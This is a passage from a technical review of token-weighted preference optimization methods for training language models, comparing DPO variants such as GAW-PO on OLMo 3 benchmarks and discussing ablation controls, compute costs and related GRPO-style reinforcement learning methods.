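The wrong number gets the highest weight in both cases, unlike with most methods in the previous section. But taking the larger score weakens the result. The pair's direction gives "34" a strongly negative score, but an unrelated dataset direction gives it 0, so the formula uses 0. The penalty on the error is then barely larger than the penalty on "3" and "=". The formula also limits how selective the weights can be, because the largest possible weight is only 2.7 times the smallest.

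The paper's examples are consistent with this. One prompt asked for a bare JSON array, and the mark that opens a code block received a high weight because it broke that instruction. In a task without that instruction, the same mark received a low weight. When a rejected answer wrongly listed the gene ASS1 as part of a drug combination, "ASS" received a high weight and the token that completes the name received a low one.

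### Comparing the methods on one model

Dutulescu and colleagues compared eight training methods by training OLMo 3 with each one and testing the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. A program can check the answers on all 11 benchmarks, so the comparison did not rely on a judge model.

| Training | Type of method | Average |
|---|---|---|
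| Fine-tuning only | – | 39.86 |
| Plain DPO | Full response | 41.02 |
| IPO | Full response | 40.66 |
| SimPO | Full response | 40.63 |
| KTO | Full response | 40.29 |
| TIS-DPO | Token weights | 41.34 |
| TI-DPO | Token weights | 40.91 |
| AAO | Token weights | 40.52 |
| GAW-PO | Token weights | 41.99 |

The three earlier weighting methods scored from 0.5 points below DPO to 0.3 points above it. These differences are hard to distinguish from noise, since scores on single benchmarks often varied by half a point or more between runs. AAO, which reduces the weight of tokens the two responses share, had shown clear gains on chat benchmarks but scored below plain DPO here. The comparison used fixed thresholds for AAO and left out one part of TI-DPO's loss, so it tested simplified versions of both methods.

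GAW-PO scored highest on 8 of the 11 benchmarks. Its biggest gains over DPO were 4.4 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.4 points on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA it scored 29.8%, below DPO (33.3%) and the starting model (31.5%).

However, GAW-PO used a learning rate of 0.00001, while DPO and most other methods used 0.000002. The β tests described in the first section are a fairer comparison, because Dutulescu and colleagues ran both GAW-PO and DPO at the higher rate. In those tests, the two methods behaved similarly at the larger β values, including the 0.1 used for the table. Much of GAW-PO's one-point lead in the table may therefore come from its learning rate.

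The methods' scores diverged when β was small. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell, and at 0.002, where DPO collapsed, it averaged 47.82, higher than DPO scored with any value of β. Its clearest advantage is therefore that it allows much more aggressive training.

### How much depends on choosing the right tokens?

GAW-PO's weights reduce the total penalty on rejected responses by about half, which could help even if the weights were on the wrong tokens. To test this, Dutulescu and colleagues trained two controls with β at 0.002. One gave every rejected token the average learned weight, 0.489, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

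| Benchmark | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| Average of the other eight | 45.20 | 44.60 | 44.35 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Uniform weights prevented most of the damage that plain DPO suffered at this β, although they contain no information about which tokens are wrong. With A_w and A_l for the log-ratios of the two responses, the margin under uniform weights is

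m = β · ( A_w − 0.489 · A_l ) = β · [ 0.489 · ( A_w − A_l ) + 0.511 · A_w ]

This is a DPO margin with about half the usual β, plus a bonus for raising the chosen response's probability. The bonus acts like a likelihood term inside the margin. Focused-DPO's ablations suggest something similar, since removing part of the rejected program from the loss helped at least as much as emphasising the error.

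The learned weights still scored 2.09 points higher than the uniform ones, so choosing tokens appears to help in itself. About four fifths of that gain comes from the three programming benchmarks, and more than half from HumanEval+ alone. On the other eight benchmarks, the learned weights lead the uniform ones by an average of 0.6 points, and mathematics scores are almost the same under all three settings. A rejected program often shares much correct structure with the chosen one, which may explain why programming benefits most from sparing correct tokens from the penalty.

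HumanEval+ scores were unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, though. In another experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single dataset direction with the average directions of two groups of chosen responses. The HumanEval+ score dropped to 63.0, about the same as with uniform weights, even though the method still chose weights by gradient alignment. With four groups, the score returned to 75.6. If a modest change in the weights can move the score by 12 points, the gap between learned and uniform weights on this benchmark is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

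The random control is also harsher than necessary, because its weights vary more widely than the learned ones. As with TIS-DPO, shuffling the learned weights within each response would be a cleaner test. Dutulescu and colleagues ran the controls at a single value of β, on one model and one dataset, so the results don't show whether the choice of tokens matters at more common settings.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, so a developer who trains once uses about two and a half times as much compute as plain DPO would. The weights come from the starting model and stay fixed, so further runs on the same data can reuse them, but the weights may become less accurate as the policy changes.

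### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples several answers to each problem and penalises every token of the worse ones equally. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that this can stop correct answers from becoming more likely, or even make them less likely. Their method, NTHR, uses hidden embeddings and prediction errors to estimate how much penalising each token would harm the correct answers in the same group, then reduces the penalty on the most harmful tokens. Removing the penalty on those tokens raised the likelihood of correct answers much more than removing it from an equal number of random tokens. NTHR improved average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points in models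 with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but the paper reports no accuracy for the random control. Dropping all penalties lowered one model's accuracy by 1.3 points, so the wrong answers were useful for training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, train without an answer key and penalise answers that disagree with the majority. They score each token by −log p · (1 − H), where p is its probability and H is the model's uncertainty at that position, scaled from 0 to 1. They penalise only the higher-scoring half of the tokens, which targets improbable tokens at points where the model was otherwise confident. For Qwen3-1.7B, penalising all tokens instead lowered average accuracy on three competition benchmarks from 44.3% to 41.6%. They did not compare this with penalising a random half of the tokens, so part of the benefit may come from penalising fewer tokens.
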